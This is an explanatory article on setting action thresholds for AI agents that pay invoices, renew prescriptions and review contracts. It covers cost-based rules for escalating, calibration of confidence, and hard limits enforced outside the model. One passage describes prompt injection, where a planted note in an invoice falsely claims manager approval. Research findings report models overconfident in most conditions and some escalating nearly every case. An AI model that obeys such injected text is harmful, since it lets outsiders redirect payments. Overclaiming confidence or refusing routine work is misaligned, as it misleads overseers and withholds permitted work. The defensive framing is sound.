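# Setting Action Thresholds for AI Agents in Finance, Patient Advice and Contract Review

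## What is an action threshold for an AI agent?

An action threshold is a written rule for when an AI agent may act alone, must ask a person first, or must not act at all. Organisations write such rules because agents, unlike chatbots that only answer questions, take actions such as paying bills, updating records and sending messages. For example, under a simple threshold, an agent pays small invoices itself and sends large ones to a manager.

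There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the common features as some independent planning, decision-making and action, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. Most current agents consist of a language model plus tools, which are software connections that let the model read a database, fill in a form or move money. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work and answers for what it does. It is often a different company from the model's developer. For example, a clinic that runs an agent on a model rented from an AI laboratory is a deployer, and must decide what the agent may do to its patients' records.

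A deployer might give AI agents jobs such as paying invoices, renewing prescriptions and reviewing contracts. The first agent compares a supplier's invoice with the order and the delivery record, then pays it. A mistake costs a known sum, which the company can sometimes recover. The second renews a prescription for a drug that a patient already takes, a task Utah is testing in staged pilots. A wrong renewal can injure someone. The third reviews a confidentiality agreement, in which two companies promise to keep each other's information secret. It compares each clause with the company's standard terms, then accepts the clause or proposes other wording. A bad clause may do no harm for years and then matter a great deal in a dispute.

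### A rule instead of a promise

Many organisations promise "human oversight" of their AI systems without specifying what it involves. In its *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026), KPMG asked 204 leaders of US organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more what triggers a decision to override an AI output. A third said that overrides happen case by case, without formal criteria. Another 43% named a confidence or quality score below a limit, and 29% named a predefined risk threshold. Respondents could apparently give more than one answer. The most popular plan for managing agent risk, at 52%, was to have a person validate outputs without overseeing each action. That plan could be strict or ineffective, depending on which outputs the person sees and what happens before they are validated.

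An action threshold is specific enough for an auditor to test, unlike a general promise. If a company's policy is that no payment above $2,000 leaves without a manager's approval, anyone with the payment log can find a breach, such as a payment of $2,001 with no approval recorded beside it. If the policy is only that "payments remain subject to human oversight", no entry in the log could prove a breach.

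Vague thresholds also send the wrong cases to people. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, design guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), lists the lack of clear criteria for escalation (handing a case to a person instead of acting on it) as a common mistake. Without those criteria, some high-risk actions go ahead unreviewed while some low-risk ones wait in a queue. Reviewing every action doesn't solve the problem, because it greatly slows routine work.

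### The five pieces of a threshold

Here is an invented rule for the invoice agent. *The agent may pay an invoice from a supplier we have paid before if the amount is $2,000 or less. It sends any larger invoice to the accounts manager and pays nothing until the manager approves. Only the finance director may change the amount.*

The rule begins with an action class, which is a group of actions that one rule governs. Here, the class is payments to known suppliers. Payments to new suppliers and changes to a supplier's bank details are separate classes, and each needs its own rule. A change to bank details involves no payment, but it lets a fraudster redirect every later payment to that supplier.

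The next two parts of the rule are the quantity it measures (the invoice amount) and the level ($2,000). The level is the part people argue about, because it trades the error cost (the cost of a wrong action) against the review cost (the cost of having a person check a case). A lower level catches more errors but reduces the automation rate, the share of cases the agent completes without a person. Some deployers will also set the level to stay under a risk limit, the highest rate of wrong actions they will accept for the class.

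The fourth piece is what happens when a case crosses the level. "Ask a manager" is incomplete, because the manager may be unavailable. AWS recommends that each approval request contain the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the task history. It also recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. The safe default for an invoice is to leave it unpaid, but leaving a heart patient's prescription unrenewed may be dangerous, so the clinic has to choose a default for each drug.

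Last, the rule names who may change it. Otherwise, an accounts manager with 300 approvals waiting could raise the level to $20,000 just to clear the queue. The agent should also be unable to edit the figure.

### What a threshold can measure

An invoice has an amount, but many actions have no such number. Deployers set thresholds on several kinds of quantity, often together. The rules below are illustrations.

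| Quantity | Example | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | Pay invoices up to $2,000 alone | The payment request |
| Reversibility | Move an internal meeting alone; ask before emailing a supplier | A person sorts actions in advance |
| Category of action | Renew blood-pressure drugs; never renew opioids | A list that the deployer keeps |
| Confidence score | Accept a clause alone only at 95% or above | An estimate by the model or a second program |
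| Number of actions per day | Stop after 50 payments and call a manager | A counter |
| Novelty of the case | Ask if the agreement contains a type of clause not seen before | A comparison with past cases |

A limit on the size of each payment works best alongside a limit on the number of payments. A limit of $2,000 per payment does not cap the total loss, since a faulty agent can make thousands of small payments, and a dishonest supplier can split one large invoice into ten. With a second limit of 50 payments a day, the most the agent can pay out before a person checks is 50 × $2,000 = $100,000. IMDA warns that agents can act too fast for oversight to stop an unauthorised action before it does harm, and a daily payment limit is a simple way to address that.

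Reversibility is harder to define. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can reschedule them after an error, with one that sends emails to outside parties. It also notes that an action may be hard to reverse because it creates later obligations, as a contract or a sale does. An action can also become harder to reverse over time. A clinic can cancel a prescription renewal until the patient takes the first tablet, and a company can withdraw its acceptance of a clause far more easily before signing the contract than after.

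A confidence score is a number meant to show how likely the agent's proposed action is to be right. It is attractive because it applies to anything, including contract clauses that have no price. Its usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Among the cases scored 90%, nine in ten should be right. If only seven in ten are, a 90% threshold lets through three times as many errors as the deployer expects.

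Novelty rules guard against distribution shift, which occurs when the cases an agent handles no longer resemble those it was tested on. An invoice agent that performed well on domestic suppliers may do badly in the month after the company buys a foreign subsidiary, even if every invoice is still under $2,000.

### Act, ask, refuse

An action threshold determines whether an agent acts alone, escalates a case and waits, or leaves the job to people altogether. A person can still check the work of an agent that acts alone. Checking before an action takes effect is called prior review, and checking afterwards is called retrospective review. AWS adds an option between acting alone and escalating, called "notify", in which a medium-risk action goes ahead but an operator is told about it.

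IMDA describes how Dayos, a business-automation company in Singapore, used all three outcomes when it gave its internal IT help desk to an agent. The company scored every type of ticket on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the work at each step. For about 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, the agent proposes a solution and the user confirms it, without an engineer. A reviewer audits a cross-section of these tickets biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and writes up a fix, and an engineer must sign off before anything runs. The agent does not work on the last 10%, which include security changes and the release of new software into live use.

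The scheme is a good example of tiered action thresholds, but it is weaker evidence that they work, because the account gives no error rates for any tier. It also shows why action classes need clear definitions. "Access requests" are in the most permissive tier and "permission modifications" are in the forbidden one, yet granting someone access usually means modifying a permission. Dayos presumably distinguishes the two more precisely, and an agent would need that distinction spelled out.

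### Instructions and hard limits

A deployer can write "never pay more than $2,000 without approval" into the agent's instructions, which the model reads before it starts work. Or the deployer can program the payment system to reject any unapproved payment above that amount. The second is a hard limit, meaning that software outside the model enforces it, so the agent cannot exceed it however confident it is.

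IMDA advises companies to enforce human approval through system-level controls where possible, because limits in the agent's instructions "may be bypassed or 'forgotten'". A model may lose track of an instruction during a long task. An outsider may also plant text that overrides it, such as a false note in an invoice that the manager has already approved the payment. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In the system-level approach AWS describes, the deployer sorts actions into tiers and encodes the tiers as machine-readable policies. A gateway between the agent and its tools applies these policies before the agent can execute anything. If the policy limit is $2,000, the gateway blocks a request to pay $9,000, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

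Software can enforce a hard limit only on something it can read, such as an amount, a count or the name of a drug. A rule like "Ask before accepting an unusually risky clause" is harder to enforce because somebody or something has to judge the risk, and in practice that is often the model itself. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists this among the open problems for agents that seek approval. A developer can tell an agent to ask before consequential actions, but it may be hard to determine reliably which actions are consequential. For confidentiality agreements, the deployer can instead use a cruder hard limit, the simplest kind, and give the agent no tool for signing anything.

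### Thresholds and levels of autonomy

Researchers were grading automation long before language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) starts its short history with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and includes the SAE levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues' scheme has become a common reference. The TrustX framework adopts it, and IMDA uses a four-step version.

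Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and name each level after the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who directs the work and asks the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares planning and execution with the agent. At level 3 the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for advice and preferences while it leads the work. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it meets an obstacle or a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, with an activity log and an emergency off-switch. In an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents alongside this one, "consultant" refers to the AI instead of the user.

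Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They describe how one imaginary agent would behave at each of the five levels, given the same model, tools and request (to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States). So a deployer who buys a more capable model doesn't have to give it more freedom.

A level describes how an agent works with its user in general, which is too coarse for most deployers. The invoice agent may run at level 5 for a $40 bill from a known supplier and at level 4 for a $9,000 one, and have no access to bank details. Thresholds set these limits for specific actions. In IMDA's terms, they narrow an agent's action-space, meaning the range of actions it can take, and its autonomy in choosing among them. Refusal rules narrow the action-space, and approval rules reduce autonomy, though by less than they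 appear to if the approver clicks without reading. Feng and colleagues likewise argue that an agent that can earn money on its own poses similar risks to one that needs one simple approval to do so.

### How common such rules are

*The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

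Rules are spreading more slowly. In its survey for the third quarter of 2026, KPMG found that 49% of organisations had defined high-risk scenarios in which they prohibit autonomous AI decisions, while 62% were building, testing or deploying agents. At least 13% of the sample was therefore building, testing or deploying agents without such a prohibition. The share with prohibitions was 43% in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026), but the six-point rise is within sampling error if both surveys had about 200 respondents, as the second-quarter one did.

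*Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice* (Blake, 2026) cites a KPMG survey released in October in which the share barring autonomous decisions in high-risk uses rose from 22% to 67% in one quarter. That survey covered only leaders of technology companies. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology Q1 2026* (2026) reported a share of 64% in the spring, so 67% is roughly a return to the level of two quarters earlier. If each survey had around 100 respondents, chance alone is unlikely to explain a swing from 64% to 22% and back. A change in the question or the answer options seems more likely than technology companies dropping their prohibitions in one quarter and restoring them in the next.

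Technology companies seem somewhat further along in writing down rules. In KPMG's *Q2 2026 AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology* (2026), 40% of the 100 respondents named predefined risk thresholds as a trigger for overriding an AI output, compared with 29% in the general survey, and 23% said they had no formal criteria, compared with 33%. All these figures come from executives describing their own organisations, and a reported prohibition may be a hard limit in a payment system or a sentence in a policy document.

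## When does it cost less to ask a person than to let the agent act?

Asking a person costs less when the agent's mistakes would cost more, on average, than the person's time. Suppose an accounts manager's check of an invoice costs $20 and a wrong payment costs $200. If the agent has a 95% chance of being right, letting it act alone costs 5% of $200, or $10 on average, which is less than the check. At 85%, letting it act alone costs $30 on average, so asking the manager is cheaper.

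### The basic rule

Call the error cost E, the review cost R, and the probability that the agent's proposed action is right p. Assume for now that a correct action costs nothing and that the reviewer catches every error. Acting alone then costs (1 − p) × E on average, while asking costs R every time. Asking is cheaper when

R < (1 − p) × E

Dividing both sides by E and rearranging gives the rule:

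Ask when p < 1 − R/E

If a review costs $20, the agent must be at least 90% likely to be right to act without one when an error would cost $200, 99% when it would cost $2,000 and 99.9% when it would cost $20,000. If a review costs as much as the error it would prevent, the threshold is zero and the agent should never ask.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost, provided the agent's estimate of p is calibrated. It also proves that a constant bias in the estimate raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it further. For example, suppose an agent handles payments where an error costs $2,000 and a review costs $20. If the agent adds three percentage points to every estimate, it will act alone on a case it scores at 99%, although the true figure is 96%. The company saves $20 on the review but takes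 on an expected loss of $80.

### Where the rule comes from

The idea is much older than AI agents. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern recognition system should reject an input instead of guessing. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates Chow's cost-based model, which assigns separate costs to a wrong classification and a rejection. The system rejects an input when the expected loss from classifying it exceeds the cost of rejecting it. This is the same as the rule above if rejecting an input means sending it to a person.

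Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives a medical version of this rule, for a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient when the diagnosis is uncertain. In the formula given by Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues in *The threshold model revisited* (2018), the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For an agent, B is R, because a correct action saves a review. H is E − R, because a wrong action causes a loss of E but also saves the review. Substituting these values gives (E − R)/E, which is again 1 − R/E. Clinicians have not used the model widely. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, its thresholds looked implausibly far from the ones doctors act on.

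Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a paper on classification when some mistakes are worse than others, points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment even if it is probably legitimate. In his example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one brings a benefit worth $20. The bank should therefore approve a $100 payment only if it is at least 85% likely to be legitimate, and a $1,000 payment only if it is at least 96% likely to be.

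Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. If a company counts a $15 late fee as a cost of asking and also counts avoiding that fee as a $15 benefit of acting, it has counted the same money twice.

A recent test supports the simple rule, though in an unusual setting. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) used a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. They assumed that a missed warm day costs as much as 100 expert reviews and a false alarm as much as three. A version of Chow's rule sent 31% of days to an expert, and its average daily cost was equal to 0.416 expert reviews. The figure was 0.596 for full automation tuned to the same costs, and 0.567 when a more elaborate estimate of the model's error risk was used to decide which days to send. The assumed costs were illustrative, and the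 result holds for days that resembled the data used to set up the system.

The river example also shows why one action class may need two thresholds. With a perfect reviewer, the system should ask when the chance of error exceeds 1% (1/100) on a day it predicts to be safe, but only when it exceeds 33% (1/3) on a day it predicts to be too warm. A prescribing agent may also need two thresholds, because wrongly renewing a drug and wrongly refusing to renew it do different amounts of harm.

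### From accuracy to a money limit

Few accounts departments want to write a probability into a payment policy, but they can use the same rule to set a dollar limit. The agent may act alone when an error would cost no more than R/(1 − p). If a review costs $20 and the agent is right 99% of the time, that limit is $20/0.01 = $2,000. This would justify the limit in the invented invoice rule, as long as a wrong payment costs the company the full amount of the invoice.

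A company often doesn't lose the full amount of a wrong payment. If it pays a regular supplier twice, for example, it will usually get the money back. If it recovers three quarters of the money it pays by mistake, on average, the limit above which the agent should ask a person rises to $8,000. But money sent to a fraudster may never be recovered, and the investigation costs extra.

The agent must also be 99% accurate on invoices near the limit. It can reach 99% overall because most invoices are small and simple, but get only 96% of the large ones right, which lowers the limit to $500.

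The review cost, R, includes more than the reviewer's wages. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds a congestion cost, the extra waiting that each minute of review causes for everything else in the queue. If a check takes $20 of a manager's time and the delay to other work costs another $10, R is $30 and the limit for a 99% accurate agent becomes $3,000. The limit should come down again in a quiet month.

A deployer can do the same calculation in units of time. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), fully checking a draft takes 27 minutes, and skipping the check loses an expected 30 minutes when 5% of drafts contain an error. Each error therefore loses 600 minutes, and the break-even error rate is 27/600, or 4.5%. In the paper's test of an AI reviewer, partial checks also had some value. The same may be true for invoices. Suppose an error costs $2,000 and the agent is right 99% of the time,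 so the expected loss without a check is $20, the same as the price of a full check. If a $5 check of the total and bank details catches four in five errors, the missed errors cost an expected $4. The total is then $9, less than half the cost of either alternative.

### When the reviewer misses errors

Even a full check misses some errors. If the reviewer misses a share m of them, asking costs R plus the expected cost of the errors that get through, which is (1 − p) × m × E. The rule becomes:

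Ask when p < 1 − R/((1 − m) × E)

With m at one half, the threshold for a $200 error falls from 90% to 80%. The money limits double:

| Agent's accuracy | May act alone up to, if the reviewer catches every error | May act alone up to, if the reviewer misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $400 | $800 |
| 99% | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| 99.9% | $20,000 | $40,000 |

All rows assume a $20 review. The formula lets the agent act alone more often when the reviewer is worse, which is uncomfortable. The arithmetic is correct, because a check that catches half the errors is worth half as much as one that catches them all. But the formula compares only two options, acting alone and asking this reviewer, and both can be bad.

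Suppose wrongly renewing a certain drug does harm equivalent to $20,000, and an agent is right 99% of the time. Letting the agent act alone costs $200 per renewal on average. Sending each renewal to a reviewer who misses half the errors costs $120, which is $20 for the review and $100 for the errors missed. A clinician who handles the renewal from the start, without the agent, spends $60 of time and makes one error in a thousand, for a total of $80. The clinic should take the action away from the agent or find a better reviewer. A deployer who looked only at the formula could conclude that more automation was safe because the reviewer was weak.

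In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) instead assumes that a fixed probability of error remains after review, whatever the agent's accuracy. The threshold is then 1 minus that probability minus R/E. If the reviewer gets 2% of cases wrong, the threshold cannot exceed 98%, even for a million-dollar error, because above that point the agent is more reliable than the reviewer. This version suits a reviewer who redoes the work, while the version with m suits one who looks over the agent's proposal and never makes a correct one wrong.

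In a related result, Yu and colleagues prove that review raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the cases the model sends over. This condition is easy to check in practice. In their river test, the model was right on about 93% of the days it sent for review, so an expert who was 90% accurate on those days would have lowered overall accuracy.

The miss rate can also depend on the threshold. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose reliability falls as cases pile up. Lowering a money limit from $2,000 to $500 may send the manager so many more invoices that he or she starts to miss errors on the large ones, so the deployer has to choose the limit and the reviewer's workload together.

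### Finding out more before deciding

Asking a person for one missing fact often costs less than handing over the whole case. Suppose a $2,000 invoice has no delivery record, and the agent estimates a 95% chance that the goods arrived. Paying the invoice carries an expected loss of $100, and sending it to the manager costs $20. The agent should message the warehouse instead, because that costs $2 of somebody's time and establishes whether the goods arrived.

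Asking a person is like ordering a test in Pauker and Kassirer's model, which sets two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without further tests above the upper one, and in between orders a test and follows the result. The thresholds depend on how reliable and how risky the test is.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied the same reasoning to language-model agents. Before each step, the agent lists possible questions and the likely answers to each, then estimates how much those answers would improve its final action. It asks the best question if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user, and otherwise acts. The tests covered guessing games, diagnosis from doctor–patient chats, flight choices and online shopping. The method needed no tuning and matched or beat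 the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was a fixed confidence threshold, which the researchers had to reset for each task and each level of burden.

Asking a question is useful only if the answer could change what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a benchmark on this principle. The benchmark hides facts from an agent, only some of which would change the best plan, and a solver computes the loss from leaving each one unknown. A good agent asks only about the facts that would change the plan. An invoice agent that asks the manager to confirm every detail of a routine bill would fail this kind of test.

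Questions can fail because people misread them, answer vaguely or don't reply. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026) include this in a model of voice agents in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*. They value a correct action at 1 unit and subtract 0.3 for asking a question. An agent then needs to be 85% sure before taking a reversible action that does 1 unit of damage if wrong, and 97% sure before taking an irreversible one that does 10. If half of all questions get no usable answer, and the agent then does nothing with no further loss, their formula lowers these thresholds to 60% and 93%. Unreliable answers make asking less worthwhile, as a weak reviewer does, but the effect is small when a mistake would do a lot of damage.

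### Waiting before an irreversible action

The agent may do best to wait when more information will arrive without its asking. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied irreversible decisions, such as developing a wilderness. They found that keeping the choice open has a value of its own when the decision-maker will learn more later. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) relates it to Dixit and Pindyck's later work on business investment.

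Suppose a five-year exclusivity clause in a contract has a 70% chance of earning the company $30,000 and a 30% chance of losing it $50,000. Accepting today is worth $21,000 − $15,000 = $6,000 on average, so an agent that considers only today's options will accept. But suppose the company can wait a month, at a cost of $3,000, and learn whether the clause would make or lose money. It would then accept only if the clause would make money, so waiting is worth $21,000 − $3,000 = $18,000 on average, which is $12,000 more than accepting today.

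*When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) splits the value of waiting in the same way, into the gain from adapting to new information minus the loss from delay. In the contract example, the gain is $15,000 and the loss is $3,000. If the company could cancel the clause for free after a month, accepting now would be better. *Metis AI* (2026) argues that AI systems built to maximise expected value will commit to irreversible actions too early, because they treat each decision as a one-off calculation. This is a fair criticism of the basic rule, which has no term for waiting, but not of expected value itself, since the $18,000 is also an expected value. The deployer has to include waiting as an option.

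Even very short waits can help. In simulations by Latif and colleagues, agents that took risky actions without waiting for the speaker to finish acted on words the speaker then corrected in 38.6% of cases. Waiting reduced this to 2.4%, with an average delay of under half a second.

### Harms without an agreed price

The rule needs a value for E, and people disagree about whether an injury or a death should have one. Governments have the same dispute. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reported in January that the US Environmental Protection Agency would stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets pollution limits. Outside researchers still calculate it. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the added harm from air pollution after the repeal of standards for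 cars and power plants at about $780 billion.

A clinic can set a threshold without estimating costs in dollars. As Elkan notes, a cost can also be wasted time or the severity of an illness, and the rule depends only on the ratio of R to E. So the clinic can ask its doctors how many routine checks they would do to prevent one wrong renewal of a given drug. If the answer is 1,000, then R/E is 1/1,000 and the threshold is 99.9%. This still implies a price for a wrong renewal, as does any threshold below 100%. A clinic that reviews renewals only below 99%, at $20 a review, is acting as if a wrong renewal costs $2,000, even if no one there has said so. It is better to state that figure so that people can challenge it.

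Deciding whether an agent should ask often doesn't require an exact estimate of the harm from a mistake. Suppose estimates of the harm from one wrong renewal run from $50,000 to $500,000. If a review costs $20, the accuracy above which the agent should act without asking is between 99.96% and 99.996%, depending on the estimate. An agent that is right 99.5% of the time falls below that whole range, so the clinic can require it to ask without first agreeing on the harm.

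A deployer may decide that no saving justifies the risk of certain actions and forbid them outright, with a rule such as "Never renew opioids." Nobody can argue such a rule away by proposing a lower value for E. But the rule also makes patients wait longer for a drug they need, so a clinic should keep its list of prohibitions short and know why each one is there.

### Rare disasters and linked errors

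Letting the agent act alone can have a lower expected cost than asking a person, yet expose the deployer to a loss it could not survive. Suppose each payment made without review has a one in ten million chance of triggering a $50 million loss. That adds only $5 to the expected cost of the payment, less than the $20 cost of a review. But a company that makes 100,000 such payments a year has a 1% chance of that loss every year, and $50 million may be enough to bankrupt it.

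The usual answer is to add limits that no saving elsewhere can outweigh, such as the daily cap on payments. Lonkar proposes something similar for errors in reading financial documents. Each critical item, such as an amount, a minus sign or an account number, has its own maximum error rate. A system that exceeds any of these rates may not process documents alone, however well it does on the other items. If no confidence threshold meets all the limits, the system stays under human review. Lonkar adds that the deployer must not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. The deployer then uses the cost rule to choose among the options that meet all the limits.

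Linked errors are a more ordinary problem. The rule treats each case separately, but an agent that misreads one supplier's invoice template will misread every invoice from that supplier. One error can also cause another, for example when the agent records a wrong price and then checks the next invoice against it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this spreading with a formula in which the harm per unreviewed action rises with the share of actions that nobody reviews. If the average harm from an action were a third of the review cost, a deployer following the basic rule would review nothing. With spreading errors, the cheapest policy in the book's example is to review about a fifth of actions. When the harm reaches 80% of the review cost, the cheapest policy is to review 92% of them. These figures depend on an assumed rate of spreading, which a real deployer would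 have to estimate, but it seems right that a low cost per error doesn't by itself justify full autonomy. A deployer can review a random sample of even the smallest payments, and can limit how many payments go to any one supplier before a person checks.

### Costs that fall on someone else

The deployer sets the threshold, but a patient or client may bear the harm. If a wrong renewal does $20,000 worth of harm to a patient and the clinic expects to pay $2,000 of that in compensation, a clinic that counts only its own losses will set the threshold at 99%. Counting the whole harm raises the threshold to 99.9%, which allows a tenth as many errors. The burden of review can also fall on the patient, who has to wait while the renewal sits in the clinician's queue.

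The people affected may also disagree about which outcome is worse. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for this in the medical threshold with a factor for how heavily a patient weighs the harm of treatment against the harm of the disease. For example, if a drug halves a 20% risk of serious illness but seriously harms 2% of those who take it, a patient who weighs both harms equally should accept it when the probability of having the disease is above 20%. The threshold rises to 40% for a patient who considers the drug's harm twice as bad.

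The remedy is to define E as the harm to everyone affected and write that definition into the threshold so an auditor can check it. Deployers have an incentive not to do this. Where the harm is serious and the victim can't easily see or prove it, a regulator's limit or a legal duty to compensate is likely to work better than the deployer's own estimate.

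## Can the agent's own confidence decide when it should ask?

An agent's own confidence can only partly decide when it should ask. The cost rule requires the probability that a proposed action is right, and an agent can easily supply a number. In most tests the number is somewhat informative, since cases with higher scores are right more often. But it is usually too high, and some models give nearly every answer the same high score. A deployer can use low confidence to pick out extra cases for a person to check, but it is much riskier to let a dangerous action skip review because the agent's confidence is high.

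### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 along with its answer. This works with any model and costs almost nothing. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that the figure is only more generated text. A model picks up from its training data the way people talk when they feel sure, but not the rate at which such statements turn out to be correct. That may explain why stated figures tend to be too high, but a deployer can still test whether they are useful.

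A second method uses token probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software can combine these probabilities into a score for the whole answer. Many commercial providers don't disclose the probabilities, which also depend on wording. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but the model splits its probability between them.

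The deployer can also run the same case several times and count how often the runs agree. If nine runs out of ten match an invoice to the same order, the score is 90%. This costs ten times as much as one run, and all ten may make the same mistake if the scan is misleading. It can also be hard to tell whether two runs of an agent agree. Lin and colleagues note that two actions match only if they have the same consequences, so comparing them is different from checking whether two sentences mean the same thing.

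Finally, a separate model can score the agent's work. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested how well five "decision models" spot five kinds of error in text. These models choose among fixed verdicts and return a probability for each. They cost between 0.5% and 10% as much as OpenAI's gpt-6-sol. The best of them matched gpt-6-sol at spotting claims that a source document doesn't support, but trailed it by 4 to 8 points on self-contradictions and broken instructions.

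### Calibration and ranking

A badly calibrated confidence score can still be useful. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometry, then had it try. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only 10% of the conjectures. Still, it resolved 4 of the 17 it had scored at 75% or more, and only 5 of the other 70. A randomly chosen success had a higher score than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time (a measure called AUROC), compared with 50% by chance.

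A deployer can often repair calibration using past cases. If cases scored 98% were right 82% of the time, the software can treat a score of 98% as 82%. It is much harder to fix scores that don't reliably rank right answers above wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1's token probabilities averaged 97% over 554 decisions, of which 53% were right. Rescaling brought the average down to 53%, but the AUROC, which measures ranking, stayed at 62–64%. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar result for a scoring model. One correction cut the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 24–40 points to 3–6 points across six benchmarks. On five of the six, however, no cut-off met an error target of 10%, because even the most confident verdicts were wrong too often.

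A threshold's usefulness therefore depends on how many of the errors fall among the low-scored cases. Suppose 900 small invoices include 30 errors that cost $500 each, and each review costs $20. Reviewing a group of invoices pays if more than 4% of them are wrong ($20/$500). If the 90 lowest-scored invoices contain 15 of the errors, 17% of that group is wrong. Reviewing them costs $1,800 and prevents $7,500 in losses if the reviewer catches every error. The other 810 invoices have an error rate of 1.9% and should go through without review. But if the 90 lowest-scored invoices contain only three errors, their error rate is no higher than that of the rest, and the score doesn't help choose which invoices to review, however well calibrated it is on average.

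### How models choose between acting and asking

An agent with a good estimate must still act on it sensibly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether eight models do this. In the four main tasks, the models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. These tasks came from records of human decisions, so the researchers knew the right answers. They used a fifth dataset, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, only as a side check.

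Each test had two turns. The model first read the case and made a prediction, with a one-sentence reason. It then saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. In most runs the case included an accuracy signal, such as a note that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. These signals covered a range of accuracies, which showed how reliable a prediction had to look before a model would act on it.

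They define a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalates half the time, according to a straight line fitted to its results. A higher threshold therefore means a more cautious model. (The paper's introduction words this the other way round.)

| Family | Implicit thresholds |
|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-9B: 56%; Qwen3.5-397B: 81% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-mini: 53%; GPT-5-nano: 91% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: 92%; Llama 3.3 70B: over 100% |
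| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B: 85%; Mixtral 8x7B: over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if the signal indicated certainty. At the other extreme, GPT-5-mini acted on predictions little better than a coin flip. Neither threshold is wrong in itself, since the best one depends on how harmful a wrong action is compared with an unnecessary escalation. But a deployer who swapped GPT-5-nano for GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions could get a very different policy without noticing. Caution did not vary consistently with model size, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger OpenAI model was less cautious.

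To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the signal, recorded how often the model escalated, and found the accuracy at which it had escalated equally often with the signal. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but this average hid large errors in single conditions, from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments. The method is indirect, and some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose, so individual estimates are rough.

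### Stating costs, reasoning and training

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct two of the models. They told each one that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, so the best threshold was 75%. They also let the models reason for longer. The table shows how often the models made the cost-optimal choice.

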